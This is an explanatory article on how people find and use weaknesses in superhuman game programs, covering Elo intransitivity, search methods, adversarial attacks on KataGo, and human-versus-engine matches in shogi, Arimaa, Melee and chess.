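# How people learn to beat game programs that normally outplay them

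## What it means to exploit a superhuman game program

Computer programs now beat the best human players at chess, shogi (Japanese chess), Go and a growing number of other games. Some of these programs also lose repeatedly to people who have studied them and practised one way of playing against them. An exploit is a way of playing that wins because of a specific weakness in the opponent and would do badly against most others. Known cases range from chess programs of the 1970s to present-day Go engines, and include poker programs and company-built bots for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II.

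Chess players had an older and looser term, anti-computer play, for choosing moves that target a machine's known weaknesses rather than moves that would be good against a strong person. Such play doesn't always work. In his 1997 match against IBM's Deep Blue, world champion Garry Kasparov opened one game with a quiet, rarely played pawn move to get the program out of its library of stored openings. He tried similar ideas in other games of the match, and they backfired.

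### When a program counts as superhuman

A program is superhuman if it wins nearly every game against the best human players under stated conditions, meaning the hardware, the thinking time and the rules. Thinking time can make a large difference. KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu published in 2019, chooses each move by examining possible future positions, and the number it examines (its "visits") is a rough measure of thinking time. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimated the strength of a single KataGo network at several visit counts, and the results ranged from a weak professional to a player far beyond any human.

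They gave their estimates on the Elo scale, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw one half. Equal ratings give 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−1)) = 1 / 1.1, or about 0.91, so the stronger player should take roughly ten points out of eleven. After each game the rating moves up or down in proportion to the gap between the actual and the expected score.

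At the time of the estimate, the top human Go player had an Elo rating of 3845. KataGo's estimated rating was about 2738 with no search. With eight visits per move it rose to about 3063, which would place KataGo among the top 500 players in the world, and past about 128 visits it was superhuman. At 512 visits it was 4500, which is 655 points above the best human and corresponds to an expected score of about 0.98. For a newer KataGo network, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) puts the superhuman threshold lower, at 64 visits.

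These numbers come from a chain of comparisons, not from matches between KataGo and the world's best player. Another Go program, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. Wang and colleagues assumed that this meant a win rate of at least 90% against the strongest human, though they acknowledge that 20 wins out of 20 only establish a rate of at least about 83% with 95% confidence. They then used games between programs to compare KataGo with ELF OpenGo. This method assumes that if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, then A beats C as often as their ratings predict.

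### Why a rating does not settle who beats whom

That assumption is called transitivity, and it fails in rock, paper, scissors, where each choice beats one of the others and loses to the other, so none is strongest. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) points out that Elo gives all three the same rating and so predicts a coin flip for every pairing, though each pairing has a certain winner. More generally, Elo ratings settle once they reproduce each player's total score against the whole pool of opponents, and many different sets of pairwise results add up to the same totals. A rating is in effect an average over opponents, so it can hide one opponent against whom the player always loses.

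Real programs form such circles too. The same paper describes one made up of an older program called Zen and two versions of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that in 2015 became the first to beat a professional on a full-sized board without a head start. One version of AlphaGo used only its value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other used only its policy network, which proposes moves.

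| Pairing | Actual win rate of the first-named | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (value) against AlphaGo (policy) | 70% | 41% |
| AlphaGo (policy) against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against AlphaGo (value) | 60% | 42% |

Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Balduzzi and colleagues got all three right by giving each program a short list of numbers, in addition to its rating, to capture the circular part of the results. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) proposes a related extension but notes that several numbers per player are harder to read as a ranking than one.

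Researchers dispute how much of this survives at the top of a game. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed that real games are shaped like a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the amount of rock-paper-scissors at that level. Circles are common among middling players and become rarer toward the tip. They also proved that Go contains a circle of at least 2^1000 strategies, though these are weak and contrived, built to signal their identity with early moves and then win or lose by arrangement. If games do have this shape, a superhuman program should rarely lose to a weaker player with an odd style.

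KataGo is a counterexample to the strict, layered version of the spinning top, in which everyone in a higher layer beats everyone below. The program that Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo beats it, KataGo beats human professionals, and most amateurs beat the trained program. Players who form a circle like this have to share a layer, which would put KataGo on a level with club players. The picture may still be right about the players one usually meets, but it offers no guarantee against an opponent who deliberately looks for a circle.

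### How the programs choose a move

A program's weaknesses depend on how it picks its moves. Classic chess programs such as Deep Blue build a tree of moves and replies to a certain depth, counted in plies (one ply is one turn by one player). They score the positions at the end of the tree with an evaluation function, a handwritten formula that adds up factors like material, control of the centre and king safety. The program then works back up the tree, choosing the highest value on its own turns and the lowest on its opponent's. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning saves most of the work. If one move guarantees an even position and the first reply to another leaves the program a rook down, it can reject the second move without examining the other replies, which cannot make that move any better. Such a program almost never misses a tactic within its search depth. Beyond that depth it relies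 on the formula alone, so it can miss a danger just one ply further on, a problem called the horizon effect.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) needs no hand-written formula. In its crudest form the program plays a large number of random games to the end after each legal move and picks the move that led to the most wins. The tree version, which Rémi Coulom named in 2006, spends its trial games unevenly. A common rule sends the next one to the move with the highest value of

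w/n + c·√(ln N / n)

where n is the number of trials the move has had, w the wins among them, N the total number of trials from that position, and c a constant. The left-hand term favours moves that have done well, the right-hand one those with few trials so far. Averaging has a cost, however. If nine of the opponent's ten replies lose and the tenth refutes the move outright, random trials score the move at about 90%, and the program needs many more of them before the one good reply dominates the average.

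AlphaGo kept the tree and used the two networks to guide it, but it still played quick trial games to the end and mixed their results with the value network's estimate. Later programs, such as DeepMind's AlphaZero and KataGo, dropped the trial games and evaluate positions with the value network alone. KataGo scores a move by adding a bonus of α · p · √(N − 1) / (1 + n) to its average value. Here p is the probability that the policy network gives the move, N is the number of positions examined so far, n is the number of those under that move (its visits), and α is a constant. Suppose α = 1 and N = 101, with invented values for the rest. A favoured move with p = 0.5, 60 visits and an average value of 0.60 scores 0.60 + 5/61, or about 0.68. An unvisited move with p = 0.01 and a provisional value of 0.50 scores 0.50 + 0.1 = 0.60, so the search explores the favoured move instead. A move that the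 policy network rates as very unlikely may therefore get no visits in a short search, however good it is.

KataGo's networks learn by self-play, in which the program plays against copies of itself. The policy network learns to imitate the search's choices, and the value network learns to predict the winner. The improved networks then make the next round of searches stronger. In an idealised form, self-play leads to a strategy that nobody can beat on average. Actual training doesn't guarantee this, because the networks get little practice in positions that their copies never reach. Wang and colleagues expect that self-play has already removed the easy exploits, leaving only those that are hard to find.

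A network of this kind can also play without search by taking a move that its policy network proposes. KataGo bots playing this way on the online Go server KGS ranked with the top 100 players in Europe. OpenAI Five, which plays Dota 2, and DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II, also act directly from a trained network, without a tree search that could catch a bad decision before they carry it out.

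### The rules of Go, as far as they matter here

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19 by 19 grid. Stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines, not diagonally, form a connected group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A lone stone has four liberties in the open and two in the corner. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group and takes it off the board, so a big group with few liberties is in more danger than a small one with many.

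A group is permanently safe once it surrounds two separate empty points, or "eyes". To capture it, the opponent would have to fill both, but a stone placed in either one has no liberties and captures nothing while the other is open. Players call a group "alive" if it can make two eyes and "dead" if it cannot avoid capture. In a standoff called seki, neither group has two eyes, but whoever plays first in the space between them loses stones, so both sides do best to leave it alone. A cyclic group forms a ring around other stones, and the cyclic attack lures an engine into building such a ring and then captures it.

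No move may recreate an earlier position of the whole board. A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. The player with more area wins, which under most computer rules means stones on the board plus the empty points they surround. People usually agree at the end which stones are dead and remove them before counting, but nearly all computer rules score the board as it stands.

When Go players are unequal, the weaker one takes Black and places two or more handicap stones before White's first move. Wang and colleagues think a professional with nine stones would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine.

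### Exploits, exploitability and frozen programs

Most game programs learn nothing from the games they play after release. A person can lose to one fifty times, changing one thing at a time, and meet the same opponent in the fifty-first game. If the program is public, as KataGo is, the person can do this at home. The program's moves can still vary from game to game because its search has randomness in it, so the player has to learn its tendencies rather than a fixed sequence of moves.

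The exploitability of a fixed strategy is how much less it earns, on average, against the opponent best suited to beating it than perfect play would guarantee. If someone plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, the best response is to always play paper, which wins half the games, loses a quarter and ties the rest. The resulting profit, a quarter of a point per game, is the strategy's exploitability. Playing each option a third of the time reduces exploitability to zero, which is the aim of equilibrium play in poker. But a strategy with zero exploitability doesn't necessarily win much, since playing each option a third of the time breaks even against everybody, including someone who always plays rock.

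A program's exploitability is how far its win rate falls below that of perfect play when it faces its best possible opponent. Nobody can compute this for a game with some 10^172 positions, but the results of any opponent that does well against the program give a lower limit. One such opponent is a trained adversary, a program trained only to beat one particular victim. The strongest adversary in Wang and colleagues' work won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays far above human level. Two perfect players who alternate colours would each win half their games, so KataGo's exploitability was at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50. A human-executable exploit is one that a person can learn and play without computer help during the game, and many weaknesses that a trained adversary finds may not meet that condition.

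Beating a program does not necessarily mean exploiting it, since the winner may just be better at the game. One could beat KataGo by training a similar program for longer or by letting it search more deeply, and nobody would call that an exploit. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for the circle described earlier, in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats an ordinary player, and that player beats the adversary. They also tracked how much computing their attacks used. Their first adversary used 0.13% of the computing that went into KataGo and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, yet it lost to amateurs.

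The attacking program staked out one corner, left a few stray stones in the areas KataGo controlled, and waited for KataGo to pass. Then it passed too, which ended the game, and the automatic count gave it the corner but gave KataGo nothing for areas that still had enemy stones in them. A person might well pass in the same position, regarding the stray stones as dead, and some observers suspected that KataGo was following an optional setting for human-style play. But the researchers had switched those settings off, and KataGo lost under rules that its developer had trained it on.

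An exploit differs from an ordinary software fault, such as a crash or an illegal move, in which the code does something its programmer did not intend. KataGo's code ran as written, but a judgement the network had learned was wrong. There is no faulty line to correct, and adding rules from outside can create new problems. Wang and colleagues tried forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer affect the result. The rule stopped the adversary in all 1,000 games. But in one position with a seki, or standoff, on the board, unmodified KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points, while the patched version had to play into the seki and lost by 25.5.

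A network can also be exploited even when it has the relevant information. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* describes another adversary, which won 91% of its games against a newer KataGo at 512 visits. It steers the game to a point where KataGo gives away two stones and needs to capture one back, but the ban on repeated positions makes that recapture illegal. KataGo's network had trained under the ban, and its input marks every move the ban forbids.

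## Finding a weakness by practising against the program

A person looking for a weakness in a program needs to play it many times before the game that counts. This requires a copy of the program or open access to it on a server. Game records are less useful because the person cannot try a new move and see the reply.

A player practising against the program tries openings and manoeuvres that strong players avoid. Self-play training includes few of these, and a program with a library of stored openings soon has to choose its own moves. Unusual moves are not enough on their own, though. In December 2011 the retired shogi champion Kunio Yonenaga made an odd king move on his first turn against the program Bonkras and lost. He made the same move in their official match the next month and lost again.

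The player then looks for replies that seem wrong. This is hard to judge, because strong programs often make moves that look bad but turn out well. When the shogi champion Akira Watanabe played the program Bonanza in 2007, several of its moves struck him as inferior, but he analysed them at length in case it had calculated something he had missed. In practice games, the player can test a suspicious move more simply by playing on from that position several times and seeing who comes out ahead.

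If the reply really is a mistake, the player repeats the line from the start to find out how often the program goes wrong, because even a serious mistake is no use if the program never makes it again.

The last step is to simplify the plan. Suppose, for illustration, that the program gives the expected reply nine times out of ten at each step. A plan that needs ten expected replies in a row then works about 35% of the time (0.9^10), while a plan that needs only three works about 73% of the time (0.9^3). The shorter plan is also easier to remember with a clock running. By leaving out one move at a time, the player learns which feature of the position triggers the program's mistake.

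### Why a frozen program favours the student

When a program does not change between games, only the player learns from them. If one unusual line of play in twenty leads the program to make a serious mistake, and the player tries a new line in every game, the chance of finding at least one such mistake in n games is 1 − 0.95^n. This is about 23% over a five-game match and about 92% over fifty games at home. The player can then rehearse the line as often as necessary.

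Practising against the program has helped some shogi players in rematches but not others. Kohei Funae lost to the program Tsutsukana in April 2013 and beat the same version on 31 December. Tatsuya Sugai lost to Shueso in March 2014 and lost again in a July rematch that lasted almost 20 hours.

A developer can make a weakness harder to exploit by having the program choose at random among moves it rates as nearly equal. If the program gives the expected reply only half the time, a plan that depends on three such replies works in one game out of eight. This protects well against memorised sequences, but less well against a weakness that appears in many similar positions, because the player only has to reach the general situation. Secrecy helps the developer more, since a player who first meets the program at the match can look for weaknesses only during the match games. Public trials, such as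 those OpenAI held for its Dota 2 bots, let many people search at once.

Updates to a program can make a player's preparation out of date. Watanabe had studied records of an older Bonanza, and in 2007 he faced an improved version on a faster computer. It still chose the opening he expected, and he won, but he said afterwards that he could have lost if it had made some defensive moves before the endgame. Developers can also fix a weakness once they hear of it, and in one poker match they did so overnight. A player who finds a weakness therefore has good reason to keep it secret until the match.

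### Shogi professionals with borrowed programs

Shogi resembles chess, but players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. Denosen was a series of matches in Japan between shogi professionals and programs. In 2013, five professionals lost three games, won one and drew one, according to *Pro shogi players defeated by computer programs* (2013) in The Japan Times. Hiroyuki Miura, a top-ranked player since 2001, lost the last game to GPS Shogi, which ran on more than 600 processors. He had relied on established openings rather than anti-computer play, and later regretted not preparing earlier and with more urgency.

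By 2015 the conditions were much more favourable to the professionals. According to slides from the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, each program ran on a single PC, and its developers had to settle on a final version several months ahead, which the professionals then borrowed to study. The slides describe this as effectively a handicap match in the humans' favour.

At that time, a shogi program left unchanged for several months fell well behind newer ones. On Floodgate, a server where shogi programs play one another, the highest rating rose by 374 points between May 2014 and May 2015. Faster hardware may account for part of the gain. If Floodgate ratings work like Elo ratings, the newer leader would score about 90% against the older one.

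The professionals won the 2015 match 3–2. They won the first two games, lost the next two, and won the last on 11 April, when Chikara Akutsu beat AWAKE by using a weakness he had found while preparing. AWAKE's side resigned, which means the program had reached a losing position, so this looks more like an exploit than a crash, although the slides attribute the loss to a "bug". Without months of study, Akutsu would have had to find the weakness during the game.

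Takuya Nagase's win over Selene in the second game was different because Selene lost by a foul, which in shogi usually means an illegal move and ends the game at once. The foul was an ordinary software fault, so although the win counted in full, it isn't evidence that Selene judged positions badly.

Having a copy of the program did not help everyone. In *Contemporary Computer Shogi (May, 2016)*, Takizawa (2016) reports that Takayuki Yamasaki studied a loan copy of the program Ponanza before their two-game match that spring and lost both games. Two years earlier, five professionals had practised for about five months against programs that the developers were not allowed to change. Takizawa reports that the programs won 4–1. Masayuki Toyoshima, the only professional to win, used barely two of his five hours, while the other four each used more than four and a half. His quick play would fit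 a game he had largely worked out beforehand.

In these three matches, professionals who had the programs in advance won four games out of twelve, one of them because the program committed a foul. It is hard to say how many they would have won without the practice, since nobody played the same versions unprepared. The programs were also getting stronger every year. By early 2015 Japanese researchers considered them level with the top professionals, and in 2017 Ponanza beat the reigning Meijin, the holder of one of shogi's most prestigious titles, in both games of their match.

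### Bot specialists in Arimaa

The computer engineer Omar Syed designed Arimaa after Kasparov's loss to Deep Blue. He wanted a game that would be easy for people to learn but hard for computers to play. Two players use an ordinary chess set, and each tries to get one of their eight "rabbits" (the pawns) to the far side of the board. Stronger pieces can push and pull weaker ones. A piece on any of the four trap squares comes off the board if no friendly piece is beside it.

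A turn in Arimaa has up to four steps, so a player has on average about 17,000 possible turns, compared with about 35 in chess. A search that would reach eight turns ahead for each player in chess reaches only about three in Arimaa. Captures make up only about 3% of steps, compared with about 19% of moves in chess. An early Arimaa program that judged a position mostly by counting pieces therefore gave a poor estimate of who was ahead.

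People who spent a lot of time beating the programs, a pastime known as "bot bashing", learned to keep the position closed, avoid tactical fights, and collect small advantages that would matter only well beyond the depth of the program's search. Top players could often win without losing a piece.

Syed offered a prize of about $10,000 a year, until 2020, to the first program that could beat strong human players on an ordinary home computer. From 2006 on, the program had to win at least two games out of three against each of three defenders. Bot specialists were allowed as defenders, and they were valuable because one defender who could reliably beat the program was enough to stop it winning the prize. The players' rankings counted only games between people, so they did not measure skill against programs. Max Manual, a defender in 2014, specialised in playing against programs and had few games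 against humans. He ranked 73rd, yet he won two of his three games against the program Ziltoid, as many as the defender ranked 12th. Three games each is too few to prove much, but the results fit the idea that beating bots was partly a separate skill.

For years, Arimaa programs had little chance against human defenders. David Fotland's Bomb, the challenger in the first five matches, won 3 of its 43 games. In 2007 Karl Juhnke beat it three times, once after giving up a dog, once a horse and once a camel, the second-strongest piece. The challengers from 2009 to 2014 won 12 of 54 games, and three of those wins came against defenders who had given up a piece. The best human players were still better than the programs, so these results do not show anyone exploiting a superhuman program. Anti-computer play probably widened the gap and let lower-ranked players hold their own.

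The Challenge ended in 2015 with a win for Sharp, a program by David Wu, who later wrote KataGo. In 2014 Sharp had scored only 6–6 against its two main computer rivals, but in 2015 it won all 13 of its games against the programs that finished second and third. It then won 27 of 29 games against people in a screening round. In the Challenge it won the first six games, which settled all three contests, and finished 7–2. Sharp still used alpha-beta search, with rules of thumb that Wu wrote by hand while analysing games between experts. Whatever the defenders had learned from earlier bots was not enough against a program that had improved so much in one year.

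### Crouching at the edge in Super Smash Bros. Melee

Super Smash Bros. Melee is a 2001 Nintendo fighting game in which players score by knocking each other off a stage and out of bounds. Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network on the game through self-play. The network earned a point for each knockout, lost one each time its opponent knocked it out, and received small amounts for damage. It played only as Captain Falcon, against Captain Falcon, on one stage.

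After the network had trained for a week, one of the researchers, a mid-level player, could hardly beat it with conventional tactics. After a second week, the team took it to two major tournaments. It scored more knockouts than it conceded against each of the ten ranked players whose results the team lists, 65 to 36 in total.

That falls short of superhuman in the sense used here, because the scores were often close (4–3 in one case) and the training covered a single matchup. The network also had a speed advantage, reacting within 33 milliseconds while people need more than 200. A later paper on the same game, *At Human Speed* (2018), notes that fairly standard self-play methods had surpassed professionals without being limited to human reaction times.

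One player found that crouching at the edge of the stage was a much easier way to beat the network than fighting it. The network stopped attacking, behaved oddly, and eventually fell off the other side, which counted as a knockout. The plan needed no fast reactions and hardly any timing, so the network's speed did not help it. Firoiu and colleagues do not say how often the plan worked or how the player discovered it. They tentatively suggest that it worked because the network had played only old copies of itself, none of which had ever crouched at the edge and waited.

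To fix this, the researchers trained six networks, one for each of six popular characters, and had them play one another for several days. None of the six showed the strange behaviour. The researchers then trained more networks against these six, and none found a similar trick that beat them, so the researchers tentatively declared the problem solved.

The test is somewhat informative, because trained networks can find tricks of this kind. In an earlier experiment, networks trained with Q-learning, a method that estimates the future reward of each possible action, played against the game's built-in computer opponent. They consistently learned to stand near the edge, take one hit, and let the opponent's second attack miss and carry it off the stage. But networks that learn from similar games may overlook the same things, and a person at a tournament had found the first weakness. Firoiu and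 colleagues do not report testing the six new networks against the tournament players.

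## Playing chess programs beyond their search depth

Chess programs from the 1970s to the early 2000s had a weakness that players could work out before the game, because it followed from how the programs searched. They could not account for anything past their search depth, a limitation that the computer scientist Hans Berliner named the horizon effect in 1973. The Melee player, by contrast, found, by chance or by patient searching, a habit that nobody could have predicted from the network's design.

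### A threat in 16 plies against a search of 10

Suppose a program that searches 10 plies ahead is about to move, and its human opponent has an eight-move plan that ends by winning a rook. The program moves on odd plies and the person on even ones, so the person's eighth move falls on ply 16. The search stops at ply 10, after only five of those moves. The rook is still on the board in every position the program scores, so the program uses its turn for something else, perhaps to win a pawn on the other side of the board.

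After three more moves by each side, the loss of the rook is exactly 10 plies away and comes within the search. The program has five moves left before it happens. If a good defence takes five moves or fewer, the program will find it and the plan fails. If the defence takes six, the program is one move too late, though it could have defended in time by starting on any of its previous three turns. For the plan to work, the threat must start beyond the horizon, and the defence must take more moves than the program has left once the threat comes into range, which is about half its search depth.

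Searching deeper takes much more computation. With 35 legal moves per turn and perfect alpha-beta pruning, a search d plies deep examines roughly 35^(d/2) positions, which is about 53 million for 10 plies and 2.3 trillion for 16. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second, so the 10-ply search would have taken it about a quarter of a second and the 16-ply search more than three hours. These are rough estimates, because real programs searched some lines much more deeply than others.

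A short horizon can also make a program throw pieces away. Suppose it searches six plies and sees that it will lose its queen on the sixth. If it gives up a rook first, the opponent must use a move to take it, which delays the loss of the queen to ply eight, beyond the search. The program therefore gives up the rook and then loses the queen as well. Developers handled many such cases with quiescence search, which keeps following captures and checks until the position is calm before applying the formula. This helped little against slow plans, in which there may be no capture or check for twenty moves.

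### What players concluded from this

Players drew several pieces of advice from the horizon effect. The simplest was to avoid tactics, because programs rarely make mistakes there, while a person may overlook something in an open, complicated position.

They also tried to close the position, meaning that the two sides' pawns block one another and the pieces have to take longer routes around them. Blocked pawns leave the program fewer legal moves, which deepens its search slightly. With 25 moves per turn instead of 35, the same 53 million positions take it to 11 plies instead of 10. But a manoeuvre around a wall of pawns can easily take several moves longer than one across an open board, so the person gains more than the program does. Behind the wall, the person can prepare an attack slowly. Keeping most of the pieces on the board also helps, since exchanges reduce the choices at each turn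 and let the program search deeper.

Getting the program out of its stored openings, or "opening book", also helped players exploit its limited search depth. Strong players have already tested the moves in the book, and without them the program has to choose its own moves in a position where little happens within its search depth. At the second computer world championship in 1977, 14 of the 16 programs had such a book. But the moves that take a program out of its book are usually uncommon because they are slightly worse, and a strong enough program keeps the advantage they give it.

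### David Levy's bet

In August 1968, at a party during an artificial intelligence conference in Edinburgh, the Scottish chess champion David Levy won a friendly game against John McCarthy, a professor of artificial intelligence at Stanford. McCarthy said a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. According to *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), Levy offered to bet McCarthy £500 that he was wrong, and their host, Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet. Levy was then earning £895 a year (*The History of Computer Chess*). Two more computer scientists joined later, and the stake more than doubled (Chessprogramming wiki).

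According to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, Levy thought a formal challenge was pointless before 1977 because no program was good enough. He then won three short matches, and each time the programmers gave up the second game after losing the first. He won the deciding match 3½–1½ in Toronto in August and September 1978, against Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the day, which ran on a CDC Cyber 176 mainframe.

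Levy opened quietly in all three of his games with White, but the game records in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Chess 1978* suggest that this only sometimes kept the game under control. In the first game, the program gave up a knight on move 12 to break into his position. By move 33 Levy was three pawns down, and he did well to draw. The third game fit the theory much better. The players traded queens on move 20, Levy lined up his rooks on one side of the board, and one of his pawns got within a square of becoming a queen. The program's side resigned on move 42. In the fourth game, Levy had Black and lost after offering a pawn on his second move, a sharp and risky choice.

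Levy's international rating was 2320. Chess 4.6, the previous version of the program, was rated 2040 on the American list, where ratings ran about 100 points higher than international ones. Even ignoring that difference, a 280-point lead gives an expected score of just over four points from five games. Levy scored three and a half. The new version was presumably stronger than the old one, and ratings from a few tournaments are rough, but there is no sign that quiet play got him a better result than his ordinary strength would have.

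Michie, McCarthy and Seymour Papert of MIT paid promptly after losing the bet, Levy wrote in a letter reproduced on the Chessprogramming wiki. In February 1979 Levy played the next version, Chess 4.8, on German television. This time he chose a wild opening, giving up a knight on move 5, and drew after 89 moves.

Levy extended the bet by only five years because he had seen how fast the programs were improving. In 1984 he beat Cray Blitz, the reigning computer world champion, 4–0. Two of the wins came from hardware failures on the program's side, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Look Back Cray Blitz*, though one of the programmers, Robert Hyatt, later said he didn't think his team could have won the match anyway.

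Levy's run ended in December 1989, when Deep Thought, built at Carnegie Mellon University, beat him 4–0 in London. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Deep Thought 1989* explains that Levy had not played seriously for more than ten years and made too many blunders. The Deep Thought team had also added 30 terms to the program's evaluation formula before the match. Playing Black, Levy set up the kind of solid position that is supposed to frustrate a computer, but he lost both games, in 42 and 34 moves.

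Kasparov had beaten Deep Thought 2–0 two months earlier. Sports Illustrated's *It's Mind Over Matter* (1989) reports that he studied 50 of its best games beforehand. In The Harvard Crimson's *Chess Champ Mates Computer* (1989), he says he played quietly with Black in the first game and tried to crush the program in the opening of the second. He won its queen on move 18. The world champion won easily even while doing what anti-computer advice warns against, but Levy, who knew more than almost anyone about playing against computers, could not win a game.

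### Kasparov against Deep Blue

Kasparov played two six-game matches against Deep Blue, the successor to Deep Thought. He won the 1996 match 4–2 after losing its first game. The last game of that match is a good example of slow play. Kasparov gained space move by move while Deep Blue did little to improve its position, and by the end Deep Blue's pieces were crammed into a corner on the queenside with almost no useful moves.

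In 1997 he applied the approach more systematically, starting one game with the quiet pawn move already described, and lost 3½–2½. His results depended heavily on colour. He scored two points from three games with White, compared with two and a half the year before, but only half a point from three with Black, compared with one and a half.

Because Black moves second, a passive setup with Black gives the program more space from the start, whereas White can waste a little time in the opening and still be about level. After the first game of his match against Deep Blue, Kasparov and his team decided that a purely passive strategy was too risky with Black. In the second game he chose a known opening, the Ruy Lopez, hoping for a closed position in which Deep Blue would struggle to find a plan.

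Against Kasparov, Deep Blue doubled its rooks on the edge of the board and waited to open a path for them. On move 37 it could have won material, as people expected a computer to do, but that would have given Kasparov active play in return. Instead, it made a quiet bishop move that shut him out. Kasparov resigned in a position that he could probably have drawn by checking the king endlessly. The bishop move surprised him so much that he alleged human help, which IBM denied.

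The style did not suit him either. He had built his career on deep opening preparation and attack, and he later wrote that while playing anti-computer chess, "I was also playing anti-Kasparov chess". In the final game he chose another solid defence, made a mistake very early and lost in 19 moves. He blamed tiredness and unhappiness with IBM's conduct.

Kasparov also had difficulty finding weaknesses in Deep Blue because he had no access to its recent games and its team could change the program between games. He based his expectations of how it would play partly on older, greedier programs. The 1997 machine was also an upgrade, so some of the drop in his score must be due to that rather than his openings.

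### Kramnik in Bahrain

Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken the world title from Kasparov, had far better conditions for his eight-game match against Deep Fritz in Bahrain in October 2002. The developers froze the program before the match, and Kramnik had a copy to practise with for several months. If a game went beyond 56 moves, he could adjourn it overnight and analyse the position with his copy.

After a draw in the first game, Kramnik won the second and third by playing slowly and building long-term advantages that lay beyond Fritz's search depth. He drew the fourth and led 3–1. In the fifth he blundered and lost. In the sixth he had the better position and sacrificed a piece to attack the king, the kind of fight in which programs defend best. Fritz defended accurately and Kramnik resigned, although later analysis found that Fritz probably could not have forced a win. The last two games were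 draws, and the match ended 4–4.

The sixth game supports the view that Kramnik should have kept to slow play, but the fifth doesn't, because a person can blunder in any kind of position. Slow play increases this risk by making games longer. If a player has, say, a 1% chance of a decisive blunder on each move, the chance of making at least one is about 18% over 20 moves and about 39% over 50.

### A blocked game, move by move

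Kasparov drew a match 3–3 with the program Deep Junior in early 2003. That November he played four games in New York against X3D Fritz, and the third is perhaps the clearest case of a strong program playing without a plan. Chess players name squares by file, a to h from White's left, and rank, 1 to 8 from White's side.

Kasparov had White and pushed his c-pawn past the centre on move 6. By move 12 his pawns on b6, c5, d4 and e3 were locked against Fritz's pawns on b7, c6, d5 and e4. Each side then had one natural way to open the position. Kasparov could advance on the a-file. Fritz could push its f-pawn to f5 and then f4, to attack the e3 pawn at the base of Kasparov's chain.

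Fritz never moved its f-pawn during the game, probably because the benefits of advancing it were too many moves away for the search to find, and its evaluation formula added little to the score for starting the advance. Meanwhile, Kasparov won Black's a-pawn on move 16. After that, no Black pawn could block his own a-pawn, though one could still capture it from the b-file.

He was in no hurry to use it. Between moves 23 and 33, he spent four moves walking his king from its starting square to the corner at a1, far from any possible attack on the other wing. That would be reckless in an open game. He advanced the a-pawn to a6 on move 29, 13 moves (26 plies) after winning the pawn. A 10-ply search from move 16 would have covered less than half of that.

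During this time Fritz shuffled its pieces behind the pawns. One knight went from b8 to d7, f8, g6 and e7 on four consecutive moves. The queen went to e6 on move 18, then to h6 and g6, and was back on e6 on move 39. The bishop that started on c8 went to e6, then d7, then back to c8. The king moved into the corner, out of it, and later back in.

When Kasparov's a-pawn reached a6, Fritz captured it with its b7 pawn. That removed the only pawn in front of Kasparov's pawn on b6, which was two squares from promotion. He brought his knights to a5 and b4, his rooks to the a- and b-files and his queen to a4, and won the pawn on a6 on move 43. Two moves later Fritz's operators resigned. Kasparov was only one pawn ahead, but Fritz had no active play and could not hold back the b-pawn for long.

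The match still ended 2–2. Kasparov had the better position in the first game, but Fritz opened lines to his king and drew by perpetual check. In the second game he ran short of time, made one serious mistake on move 32 and lost. He played cautiously in the fourth and drew.

### Nakamura against Rybka

The American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura took the method further in 2008, in an online game against Rybka, then the top engine, with three minutes per side. According to Copeland, in *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*, strong players on the Internet Chess Club had been managing to draw against the engine by closing the position. They improved by trial and error, while the engine repeated the same strategic mistakes. Copeland watched these games live but calls his memory of them slightly shaky.

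The game began with a weak opening that Nakamura didn't try to punish. He let Rybka gain space until the pawns were completely blocked. Then he twice gave up a rook for a less valuable piece. By the usual count Rybka was now well ahead, but rooks need open lines and there weren't any.

He could then rely on the rule that a chess game is a draw if 50 moves pass without a capture or a pawn move. Fifty moves are 100 plies, so a program searching 10 plies ahead would detect the draw only after 45 moves. Rybka's evaluation counted it as winning, so it avoided the draw in the only way it could, by pushing a pawn and opening the position, which was a serious error. Now very short of time, Rybka also missed a chance to set up a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side cannot break into. Nakamura broke through, promoted most of his pawns to bishops for fun, and gave checkmate on move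 271.

This is a true exploit, because giving away two rooks would lose against most strong opponents, and the plan relied on the engine's count of material and its preference for avoiding a draw. But Rybka had only three minutes for 271 moves, about two-thirds of a second per move, and Copeland attributes part of the collapse to time trouble. The game is therefore little evidence of how Rybka would have done with hours to think.

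### Did it beat ordinary strong play?

Match scores give some idea, though nobody ran the obvious experiment of having equally strong people play the same program in different styles.

| Match | Person's score | Program's score | How the person played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy–Chess 4.7, 1978 | 3½ | 1½ | Mostly quiet, one sharp loss |
| Levy–Cray Blitz, 1984 | 4 | 0 | Two wins through hardware failures |
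| Kasparov–Deep Thought, 1989 | 2 | 0 | One quiet game, one direct attack |
| Levy–Deep Thought, 1989 | 0 | 4 | Out of practice, many blunders |
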